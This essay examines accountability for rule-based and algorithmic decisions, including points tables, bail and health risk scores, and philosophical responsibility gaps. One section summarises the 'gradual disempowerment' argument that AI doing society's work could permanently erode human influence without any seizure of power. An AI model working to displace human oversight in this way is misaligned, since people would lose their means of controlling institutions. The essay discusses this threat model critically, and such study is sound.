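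Porter's history helps to explain why a benefits office might prefer a points table to an experienced visitor. But outsiders are sometimes right to distrust officials, as with the Dutch grants official who judged an applicant by his car. A table protects such an official from blame, but it also stops him from judging applicants that way. The Corps had to show its calculations because powerful critics kept asking for them, so in that case accountability led to the numbers. Numbers work as an accountability sink when the critics go away or cannot question the formula, and the official can still point to it.

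### When it helps to shield people from blame

Sustrik accepts Davies's diagnosis and even claims that process in any bureaucracy is fundamentally a way of avoiding responsibility. But he also argues that people should often want to limit accountability, which is the main objection to treating accountability sinks as an evil. Tenure, for example, lets a scientist pursue an idea that may fail. Investors in start-ups expect many founders to lose the money and don't punish them for it.

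His more dramatic examples come from emergencies. After a gunman attacked a concert in Las Vegas on 1 October 2017, hundreds of wounded people arrived at one hospital. The doctor in charge of triage (sorting patients by urgency) handed it to a nurse, although textbook practice is for the most experienced doctor to do it. Nurses carried drugs in their pockets because the dispensing machine, with its fingerprint scanner, was too slow. When the hospital ran out of ventilators, the doctor proposed connecting two patients of similar size to one machine.

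The other case is a collision at Los Angeles International Airport on 1 February 1991. A controller, Robin Lee Wascher, cleared a jet to land on a runway where she had told a smaller plane to wait, and 35 people died. When she realised what must have happened, she went back to the tower and told her supervisor. Nobody punished her, and she later gave investigators a full account. They found that the ground radar at her station was out of order, that lights on a new terminal obscured her view of the waiting plane, and that she had been searching for information another controller should have passed on. Dismissing her would not have fixed any of these problems, and the threat of dismissal would have given the next controller a reason to keep quiet about a mistake.

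Several readers replied that these examples instead show people accepting responsibility. The doctor broke the process and took responsibility for the result, when he could have followed the textbook and escaped blame. Wascher came forward when she could have stayed silent. Sustrik's story about protective equipment in the pandemic is similar. British officials planned to ship it slowly from China, as they always had, until Boris Johnson told them to ignore the rules and accepted full legal responsibility himself. One commenter, who agreed with Sustrik about tenure-like protection for researchers and founders, could not see how the doctor or Wascher fitted the idea of a sink.

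The readers are right about most of the cases, and Wascher's case shows where the disagreement lies. Sustrik is talking about protection from punishment, while Davies's definition is about information that never gets back to the people in charge. Wascher escaped punishment, but she explained herself to a body with the standing to question her, and the authorities learned about the radar and the lights from her explanation. At the airline gate, by contrast, nobody is punished and nobody learns anything. Anna needs the people who wrote the points table to find out about husbands who cannot lift, and she would gain nothing from a clerk's dismissal.

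Blameless inquiries have limits. One reader mentioned an airline captain who had switched off a ground-warning system while deliberately breaking regulations. If the inquiry had blamed no one, the captain would presumably still be flying. Another reader described "just culture", an approach used in aviation and health care that excuses honest mistakes but allows punishment for recklessness and malice. Sustrik agreed that relaxed accountability makes no sense when someone acts in bad faith, and that purchasing departments need rigid rules because staff are tempted to favour their friends.

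### Institutions that need people to run them

The Las Vegas doctor could ignore the textbook because a person was doing the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies depend on having people do the work, more than anyone notices. It says that governments and economies serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions cannot function without human work and thought. If artificial intelligence does more of that work, both kinds of influence weaken.

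A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them productive. Its police and soldiers can refuse orders, so it cannot mistreat the families they come from too badly. Officials apply its laws with discretion, even when the laws are rigid on paper, as Lipsky argued about street-level workers. If machines replaced the taxpayers, soldiers and officials, each of these restraints would disappear. This could happen without any machine seizing power, and every step may look like better service, with less petty corruption and faster decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think people's eventual loss of influence could be permanent, and so complete that they might struggle even to feed themselves.

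Arendt anticipated part of this in 1969. She wrote that no government has ever rested on violence alone, because even a dictator needs secret police and informers who will obey him. When soldiers in the Hungarian Revolution stopped obeying, weapons changed hands within hours. She thought only "robot soldiers" could alter this, by letting one man with a button destroy whomever he pleased.

Elected politicians might stay in office but lose control by approving laws and policies that machines had drafted. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this to China under the Ming dynasty. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for himself, but the work then required a Grand Secretariat to draft his decisions. The secretaries gained control over the results, because rejecting a draft meant working through the matter again and writing a new one. A person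 who signs a machine's draft may likewise become a "liability sponge", who remains formally accountable and allows the organisation to say that a human decided.

The historical evidence for the larger argument is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens because they don't need their taxes. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Human officials are also an unreliable safeguard. In her lecture on dictatorship, Arendt recalled that few people even in Nazi Germany wholeheartedly agreed with the regime's last crimes, while a great many were perfectly willing to commit them. Officials' ability to refuse is a safeguard only if they use it, although replacing them with a threshold in a computer program removes even the possibility of refusal.

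Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, because people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that companies which profit from replacing workers will spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. That is a reason to expect weaker opposition, but it doesn't show that the opposition will lose. The Australian Senate's vote to restore the override is a small example of the resistance Jedlička has in mind, though it has not yet given assessors their power back.

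## The view that a written rule is easier to hold to account than a person

Critics of numerical rules often compare them with a wise official who visits Anna, notices how frail her husband is and pays her. Defenders of the rules reply that she might just as easily have met an official who was tired or disliked her, and that nobody could have proved that afterwards. Anna also does badly under the points table, but anyone who reads it can see how that happens, and the council can change it for everyone. Defenders also argue that formulas usually predict better than people do.

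### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started this argument in 1954 with a short book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He collected about 20 studies in which professionals and a formula predicted the same outcomes, such as which parolees would reoffend. The professionals could weigh the facts however they liked, while the formula combined them in a fixed way. In all but one of the studies, the formula did at least as well.

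Later researchers added many more comparisons. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average across studies of health and behaviour. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and professionals did so in only 6% to 16%. The professionals' experience made little difference. They did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which gives some reason to doubt that a visit to Anna's house would settle her case.

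Many professionals objected that statistics describe groups, while they have to decide about one person. Grove and Meehl rejected such objections in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, after reviewing 136 studies. For example, a patient may have to choose between an operation that nine in ten people survive and one that five in ten survive. The patient will have only one operation, but the group figures are still a good reason to choose the safer one.

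These studies all concern prediction, but many public decisions don't involve predicting anything. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, gives the example of whether an employer punished a worker for union activity. An official should decide what happened from witnesses and documents rather than from correlations. Anna's case is different again, since no later event will show whether she should have had the allowance, so nobody can count how often the points table gets such cases right.

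### Why a crude formula can win

One reason for this view is that people are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. They had underwriters at an insurance company price identical risks. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes the same problem in criminal courts, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge's decisions vary from day to day.

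The cost of this variation is easy to underestimate. Suppose the right score for a case is 50, and a formula always gives 56. A group of officials average exactly 50, but their individual scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10, which means that about two thirds of them fall between 40 and 60. Statisticians commonly measure error by squaring each miss and taking the average, which works out as

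average squared error = bias² + noise²

For the formula this is 6² + 0² = 36, and for the officials it is 0² + 10² = 100. The formula does better even though it is wrong every time. But an average does not show who bears the error. If the formula is 6 points out only for people with a certain illness, they bear all of it, whereas the officials would at least have given them a chance of a fair score.

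The exact weights also matter less than people expect, as Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave the same students (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Adding up grades, test results and the standard of the applicant's previous college, with equal weights, gave a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' ratings.

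Equal weights work because good predictors tend to be correlated. Students with high grades usually have high test results as well, so shifting weight from one to the other changes few places in the ranking. Weights calculated from a small sample also partly reflect chance, and rounding them can remove some of that effect. *Psychological AI* describes a method that predicts who will miss a court date by selecting the useful facts, calculating their weights and then deliberately rounding them.

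Meehl also described when a person should ignore the formula. If it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that he has just broken his leg, the colleague is right. Discretion is most useful for facts like this, which are too rare to put on a form. The frailty of Anna's husband is probably not such a fact, because frail spouses must be common among people who need help at home, and the town could add a question about them.

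### Judges and bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares a learned model with judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Judges are supposed to base this decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The researchers used several hundred thousand cases from New York City and gave the model each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court, so the main outcome was a missed court date, which the paper calls "crime" for short.

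The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done at home. If the model would release someone whom a judge jailed, no record exists to show which of them was right. The judge may also have noticed something in the courtroom that the data leave out. (Dawes's example has a similar flaw, since teachers could only rate the students whom the committee had admitted.)

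Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the differences between judges. Some are more lenient than others, and the courts assign cases to them roughly at random, so each gets a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers use the model to rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and imagine jailing the riskiest 10. The other 80 were actually released, so the records show how many of them missed court. If fewer did than among the strict judge's 80, the model chose the extra people to jail better than the strict judge did, which is what the researchers found in the real data.

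This test only covers people whom some judge released. To estimate what would happen if the model ranked every defendant, the researchers inferred how jailed defendants would have behaved from the records of similar defendants who were released. In that simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges may care about more than missed court dates, so the researchers also checked other outcomes and found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime. The model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

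Much of the gain came from extreme cases. Judges released about half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court.

### Later tests in courtrooms

No judge followed the New York model, and trials of the scores that courts use have had less impressive results. The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges, uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score their risk of missing court and of being arrested again. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a trial in which the judge saw a risk score in randomly chosen cases. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with a language model would have made them less accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review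 of AI and judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had modest effects at most.

These trials don't refute the New York result, because the PSA is much cruder than the New York model, the judges worked elsewhere, and language models have improved a great deal since 2024. But a court that buys a risk score does not get the New York model, so it should not expect that model's 24.7%.

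The evidence on other scores is also mixed. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 undisclosed variables, predicts no better than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated that kind of experiment and again found that people and algorithms did about equally well, but on three other data sets the algorithms did better. The gap was especially wide when participants were not told immediately after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such quick feedback, so the conditions that favoured the online workers were unrealistic. A formula may well be worth using, but somebody has to test it against the people it would replace, in the setting where it would be used.

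### Examining and correcting a rule

Even a formula that predicts no better than an official might be easier to hold to account. An auditor could run ten thousand old applications through Anna's points table overnight, raise washing from 25 points to 30, and count how many more people would qualify and what it would cost. The auditor could also change one answer, such as whether the applicant lives alone, and see whose result changes. An official can't be tested in the same way, because they would remember the old cases when asked to decide them again.

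The reasons officials give for a decision may not be the real ones. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people often cannot report what influenced their judgement, and that they make up explanations afterwards without knowing it. Caputo argues that American courts came to check paperwork instead because they could not observe officials' thinking or follow their technical expertise. Agencies responded by writing records that would survive a court case. Revising a single number in the air-quality rules took three years and produced a 200-page preamble.

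Caputo wants government to be "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand why it made a decision and who was responsible. He thinks AI could help, particularly with routine benefit claims. When one of thousands of human adjudicators is biased, an appeal corrects one decision and probably changes little about the next, whereas a court-ordered correction to an agency's algorithm applies to every case the algorithm handles. As with the Dutch travel-expenses rule, though, the advantage depends on how soon somebody finds the error.

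In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, the blogger Andy Masley says he thinks people who share the 1979 sentence really mean that nobody can socially punish a computer, and that punishment is only a clumsy way to improve behaviour. When a Waymo self-driving car ran over a cat in San Francisco, engineers could study the recordings and change the software. Changing a human driver that directly would take brain surgery. Masley thinks human drivers probably kill 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many of them drive off before anyone can read the number plate.

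Masley is right that engineers have more power over software than an employer has over staff. In Bovens's terms, though, reprogramming is control, and accountability would mean that someone outside Waymo could make the company explain itself. Masley answers that Waymo has a strong reason to fix the problem because its name is on the car and bad publicity costs it money. The town lacks that incentive in Anna's case, because only she and her husband read the refusal and it saves the town money.

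The most accurate rules may be the hardest to examine. In 1960 the American aviation authority barred anyone aged 60 or over from flying for an airline, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Bell points out that this grounded many pilots who were at lower risk than younger colleagues. A rule that used several health factors would have made fewer mistakes, and a learned model that used hundreds would perhaps have made fewer still. But such a model might rely on connections that make no sense to anyone. Bell imagines one that predicts people's taste in shoes from the fruit they eat at breakfast. Courts expect a regulation to have some intelligible link to the harm it is meant to prevent, and the model's creator may be unable to identify one.

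Rounded weights ease this conflict where they lose little accuracy, and an agency should have to show that a complicated model predicts much better before it gives up a rule that people can read. An agency can also use software to check people's decisions. The US Social Security Administration has a program that finds errors in adjudicators' draft decisions on disability benefits and identifies judges whose decisions are unusual. The judges still decide, but their decisions become easier to audit.

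### A health score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, an audit published in 2019 by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, supports both the defenders of numerical rules and their critics. It examined a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as more attention from nurses. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for consideration. The researchers compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital with the patients' medical records.

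At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The developers had left race out of the data. The disparity arose because they had chosen to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But American health care spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so their scores understated how sick they were. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 18% to 47%.

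An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because the score predicted cost accurately. The researchers found it by comparing the score with how sick patients were, which was what the hospital wanted to know. Anna's town makes a similar, smaller mistake when it gives 5 points for a hospital stay. A stay measures the care someone has received, so a woman who remains at home because nobody else can look after her husband gets no points.

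Bail scores can have the wrong target too. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied the PSA in a randomised trial in Utah. Among defendants whom judges released without seeing the score, 17% of those it would have recommended for stricter conditions were rearrested within two years, compared with 10% of those it would have recommended for release. So the score seems to distinguish higher risks from lower ones. But it predicts what defendants will do if released without bail, and a judge also needs to know how bail would change their behaviour.

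Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups. Some would stay out of trouble whether or not a court set bail, and some would be arrested again either way. Bail would prevent a new arrest in the third group and cause one in the fourth, perhaps because the defendant lost a job while in jail. No one can tell from a high score whether bail would prevent a new arrest. The researchers propose scores that account for both possible decisions and place explicit values on harms such as jailing someone who would have done nothing wrong. They have not built such a score for courts to use, and people would still have to agree on the values.

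*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing whether to predict something, which outcome to predict and how to measure accuracy are all value judgements. It discusses a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges considered a defendant's age as well as the risk of reoffending. Youth raises the predicted risk, but a judge may think a young offender deserves a second chance. A better prediction would not settle whether the risk or the offender's youth should count for more.

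### What happens after an audit

Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the company that made the score. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The company and the researchers then tried a new target that combined health with cost. This reduced the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score by 84%.

In a 2019 newspaper essay, Mullainathan, who worked on both the health and the bail studies, compared the health score with an earlier experiment on employers. He and Marianne Bertrand had answered job advertisements with thousands of invented CVs, and employers had called back applicants with typically White names about 50% more often. That experiment took months, and nobody knew how to change the minds of all those employers. Diagnosing the problem with the health score took a statistical analysis, and it could be repaired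 by changing the score's target. The comparison is fair, although the bail study shows that researchers can also find patterns in human decisions if someone keeps good records.

However, the health audit depended on the researchers' unusual access to the score, the data behind it and the patients' later records. No patient could have discovered the bias from their own score, and hospitals had used the product for years. The audit led to a repair because the company chose to cooperate. Obermeyer and colleagues were not a forum in Bovens's sense and could not have forced it to cooperate. In Australia, outside experts could not check the whole calculation because the IAT's equations were unpublished.

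Caputo proposes legal duties to replace this reliance on goodwill. Agencies would keep a file on every AI system they rely on, recording its purpose, data, tests, known faults, changes and the officials responsible. If an update substantially altered outcomes, the agency would have to announce and explain it, because it would in effect have changed the rule. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had passed a proper audit, but challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

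Caputo acknowledges that this could fail in several ways. A language model may explain a refusal with a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the actual result. Officials may approve whatever the system recommends, which is known as automation bias. Suppliers may resist audits, or make it too expensive for an agency to leave them. Agencies may also practise what he calls "value laundering", hiding a political choice inside a technical setting and then blaming the machine. His remedies include random checks on reviewers, audit rights in contracts and a written account of how the agency made each political choice. He also accepts that his file will be one more layer of paperwork if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems.

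Caputo underrates a risk in the presumption in favour of audited systems. An auditor could confirm that Anna's town tests and monitors its software and adds the points correctly, and a court might then never ask why washing is worth 25 points. Anna could challenge the number, but she would probably need a statistician to show what was wrong with it. Whoever hears her challenge would also need the power to reopen old cases. Caputo warns that cancelling all of an algorithm's decisions could leave millions of people in limbo, including many whom the flaw never affected, so he would often let the decisions stand while the agency corrects the system. If the town then rewrote its table, the next applicant with a frail husband would get the allowance, but Anna's refusal would stand unless someone ordered the town to recalculate it.

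## The view that somebody is always responsible

Anna's refusal might stand for years without any forum reviewing it. Some philosophers would say that the people who set the points were responsible for it all that time, whether or not anyone asked them. Much of their case is a reply to Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that certain machines could do harm for which no person was responsible.

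### Machines that keep learning

Matthias begins with the way people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If a device works as its manual describes, the operator answers for what happens, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does. Someone who burns down their house with a candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault. The manual (or, for a candle, common knowledge) gives the operator control by telling them what to expect. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

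1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have control over it.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. So when such a machine does harm by following rules it has learned, neither of them is responsible, and nobody else is either.

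One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift has adjusted its own settings since it was installed. Engineers may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but the lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors.

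The weak point is the second premise. The maker cannot predict this particular wait, but knows that the lift will sometimes behave unpredictably. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. The manager doesn't know whom the car will hit, but knows enough to deserve blame. Matthias half concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He calls that a different point, but it seems close to the same one, since people usually blame a person who takes risks with others' safety for the harm that follows.

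A machine can still cause harm even if its makers tested it properly, warned everyone and took only reasonable risks. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that nobody is to blame in such a case but deny that this is a problem. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took due care, and that society accepts this as long as engineers have made the risk as low as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this lets engineers decide how much risk is acceptable. Courts used to let doctors define reasonable care in much the same way, but have been moving away from that, partly because a profession's opinion can reflect its own interests.

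### A threshold that people wrote by hand

None of this applies to Anna's points table. Matthias himself says that in traditional software, where a programmer writes every line, the errors are always the programmer's. (That is hard on a programmer who faithfully copied the council's numbers, but the responsibility then belongs to the council.)

The table doesn't change after the council adopts it, and it is simple enough to check by hand. Stairs, washing and living alone give eight possible combinations, which the council could have written out. Without a hospital stay, only applicants with all three reach the threshold, with 55 points. So an applicant who lives with another person, however frail that person is, must have been in hospital that year to get the allowance. The council could have foreseen that the table would refuse anyone in Anna's circumstances.

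The council could have known the result and could have changed it, so both of Matthias's conditions are met. Its members are responsible, but Anna has no forum that can make them explain themselves. Calling this a responsibility gap would be a mistake, and a convenient one for the council, because it would make people's failure to ask questions look like a fact about machines.

Many scores fall between the points table and the lift. Nobody chose each weight in Australia's IAT, but the weights do not change as assessors use the tool. The department could rerun old assessments to see in advance who would lose money. Matthias points out that people can learn what a trained neural network does only by testing it, and that they cannot see what information it lacks, but that is a good reason to test it thoroughly. Predicting the effects of a learned score takes more work than predicting those of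 a points table, but an agency that chooses not to do that work can hardly plead ignorance afterwards.

Responsibility is harder to assign when software is old. Even the experts could not trace the decision rules in the Dutch child-benefit system, so a programmer who joined late may not have known what a change would do. The managers who kept adding to the system for years can less plausibly claim the same.

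### Four gaps in a scored decision

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept is defective and should be split in two, one for problems of knowledge and one for problems of control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide it into four. They think that Matthias described only one kind of gap and that a large bureaucracy can produce gaps without machine learning.

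The kind he described is a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame because nobody intended, foresaw or controlled the harm. Suppose a bank closes a customer's account after her fraud score jumps. One supplier had changed how it labels foreign payments, another had retrained the model in the same week, and either change alone would have been harmless. If nobody could reasonably have expected the combination, nobody is to blame for the loss of her account.

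A gap in moral accountability opens when people can no longer explain their own actions to each other. For example, a recruiter might turn down an applicant because software scored the application 61 and the threshold was 65. When the applicant asks why, the recruiter doesn't know. After a few hundred such refusals, the recruiter may stop thinking of them as her own decisions.

Public accountability, the kind Bovens defined, weakens when private contractors or unseen technical staff make the important choices, or when an agency withholds part of the calculation, as Australia's health department did with the IAT's equations.

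The remaining gap is in what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility, which concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Designers and users may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it. A team that builds a hospital score might check that it predicts costs, because that was the assignment, and assume somebody else is checking whether it identifies the sickest patients.

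The four gaps can occur separately. Anna's town has no gap in culpability, but it has one in public accountability and probably one in active responsibility. The gaps also need different remedies. Software that explains its scores would help the recruiter, but it wouldn't have helped the bank's staff foresee two changes colliding.

The bank's case suggests that "somebody is always responsible" is false if it means that somebody always deserves blame. It is more plausible as a claim about accountability, since a regulator could make the bank explain the closure and reopen the account even if nobody was at fault.

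### Answering without being at fault

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology has not opened a gap in responsibility. He therefore disagrees both with pessimists, who would halt the new systems, and with optimists, who hope to bridge the gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible process in which people ask each other for reasons, object to bad ones and demand amends. People, including the bank's customer, can do this without first finding a culprit who foresaw everything. Tigard goes further than most people who deny the gap, because he thinks the process can include the machines themselves.

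In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze suggests that developers are like parents. Parents cannot fully control or predict what a child does, and people don't blame them as if they had done it themselves. But people still expect them to apologise, explain and put things right. Goetze calls this tie "moral entanglement" and believes that developers and the organisations using their systems have it too. In Goetze's view, they should explain the system's decisions, repair its mistakes, and replace it if its decisions cannot be explained. This is sensible advice for those willing to follow it, but it gives customers no way to make a bank do so.

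Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, treats accountability as a practice that people build over time. When a bridge collapses, investigators ask whether a beam was flawed, the designers specified the wrong size, the builders installed it badly or someone allowed too much weight on the bridge. Each question relies on an established standard and leads to the people who should have met it. Algorithms have few such standards, and there is little agreement on how to select the data, when a model is accurate enough or whether to use one for a given decision. Like Busuioc, Johnson holds that people must be the ones to answer for algorithms. For her, these are the designers and users, and she applies this to ordinary software as well as to AI.

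Johnson adds that demanding an explanation can help to create the duty to give one. Something like this may have happened in Australia, where the department published information about its funding algorithm after months of questions from senators and during the Ombudsman's inquiry. But people assessed before then did not have that information. Her argument shows that people can build a practice in which somebody answers for decisions, but it does not show that somebody already does.

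### Responsibility lost by design

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, also deny that a gap is inevitable, but unlike Tigard, they would not include machines in the process. Holding officials responsible works because people reliably mind losing their rank, money or liberty. A programmer can make software respond to penalties, but can just as easily remove that response or delete all memory of the penalty. Switching off a faulty program is therefore maintenance, and they suggest that calling it accountability would be like saying that someone who swats a fly has held it responsible.

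Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost, particularly when people treat the machine as the accountable party. The concept is closely related to Davies's accountability sink. They argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions about the software and the organisation around it, and that an institution whose design allows one is negligent.

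Their framework has three requirements. Every decision that AI affects needs a clear line of human accountability, which in a democracy ends with elected politicians. Staff must be able to verify that the system is working correctly. An agency should not use AI where it would weaken the agency's faithful execution of the law or its ability to keep the state stable over the long term. The people in the line of accountability need both something to lose and real discretion. By this test, the IAT's assessors cannot be held accountable for a funding level because they lack discretion over it, but the people who took that discretion away can be.

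Schmitz and Bryson don't accept a program's opacity as an excuse. Managers supervise staff without knowing exactly how they think, and an official can check whether a program has found the disputed points in two documents without knowing how it did so. They believe such checks will always be feasible in a bureaucracy as long as people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out.

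That is too optimistic about scores. An official who reads Anna's refusal can confirm that she has 45 points, but not that 45 is the right number for her. Only the results of many cases can show how well a score predicts who will miss a court date. The agency, rather than the official handling one file, therefore has to check the rule as a whole.

The problem of many hands also arises among the designers. Consultants, statisticians, senior officials and ministers all contributed to the IAT, so calling something a design decision doesn't show which of them made it. A forum can still hold the department responsible as a body, so that people can get a remedy without waiting for the blame to be divided.

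### Paying without proof of fault

The law can go further and make a party liable whether or not it was at fault. Nissenbaum proposed in the 1990s that software developers should be strictly liable for their products, like the makers of hazardous materials. If the same rule applied to the bank, it would have to compensate its customer even though no member of staff could have foreseen the closure. Nobody would be any more to blame than before, but the bank would bear the cost instead of the customer, which would give it a reason to insist that its suppliers warn it about changes.

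Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on legal liability alone, which they call "legal solutionism". A rich company can treat compensation as a business expense. Liability also requires provable harm, so it does nothing about a reckless practice that has not hurt anyone yet. A town pays damages with its taxpayers' money, and the councillors who set the points may hardly notice. A 2017 European Parliament resolution raised the idea of making machines legal persons. This would be worse for the reason Schmitz and Bryson give, which is that a machine would not mind being sued.

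### The Accountability Horizon theorem

The newest argument for a gap is mathematical. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, study groups in which people and AI agents (programs that plan and act with some independence) keep reacting to each other. They propose four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome among the members of such a group:

- Attributability: only members whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
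- Foreseeability: no member's share can exceed the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member has a share that is more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is how much of its behaviour falls outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how much of what it believes the supervisor cannot infer. Let *a* be the lowest such product among the AI agents in a feedback loop with *n* members, counting both people and machines. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes arise only from the loop as a whole, and that no member can foresee these with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability axiom, the shares then add up to at most

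*n* × (1 − *a*)

If this is less than 1, some responsibility is left over, and the attributability axiom forbids giving it to anyone outside the loop. The axioms therefore contradict each other whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a limit called the accountability horizon.

One of the invented examples is a trading firm whose smallest loop has three members, with *a* = 0.621. The maximum is 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is just enough to assign all the responsibility. If the agents become more independent and *a* rises to 0.7, the maximum falls to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits and explanations cannot fix this unless they make the agents less autonomous.

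Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the formulas on 3,000 simulated groups but have not measured any real system. They acknowledge that the test shows only that the model is consistent with itself. The theorem also requires a loop, so it does not cover processes that run one way, from a form to a score to a letter, such as Anna's table and the IAT.

The foreseeability axiom is hard to accept even for loops. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. The man foresaw the death with a probability of one in six, so the axiom limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth. Nobody else did anything, so no one would be responsible for the other five sixths, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the axiom with a legal principle that ties liability to the probability that the defendant caused the harm.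 But that principle is for cases where it is uncertain who caused the harm, and the man with the revolver certainly caused the death.

A defender of strict liability would reject this axiom, because strict liability makes people pay for harm they could not foresee. So does joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of several defendants. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite joint and several liability as a precedent for systems beyond the horizon.

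Someone who wants to hold the institution responsible would also object that the proof's use of attributability treats everyone outside the loop as having no effect on the outcome, which excludes the executive who bought the agents and the engineers who connected them. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can rest on what the group caused collectively. Accountability in Bovens's sense also does not have to be divided into shares that add up to 1, since the trading firm and its software supplier can each owe a regulator a full explanation.

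The theorem does show that a firm that wants highly autonomous agents in a loop with its staff must either leave nobody responsible for some harm or hold somebody responsible for more than they could foresee. Strict liability does the second, which at least lets the firm know in advance who will pay.

### Whether a gap can be welcome

The philosopher John Danaher questions the assumption that a gap in responsibility is always bad. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody. If two people need the last place in a care home equally badly, an official who picks one fails the other and may feel guilty for years. People can pretend that such choices are not tragic, make someone accept the burden, or delegate the choice. Danaher argues that delegating it to a machine can do less harm than delegating it to another person, who would then feel the guilt. But this benefit depends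 on people accepting that, for some outcomes, nobody is to blame.

This is a humane argument, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable. It works best for the official who would have had to choose between the two applicants. It is much weaker for the minister who decided how many places to fund, and who should still have to explain why only one was left. Refusing Anna was a tragic choice only if the council knew about frail husbands when it set the points and could not afford to count them.

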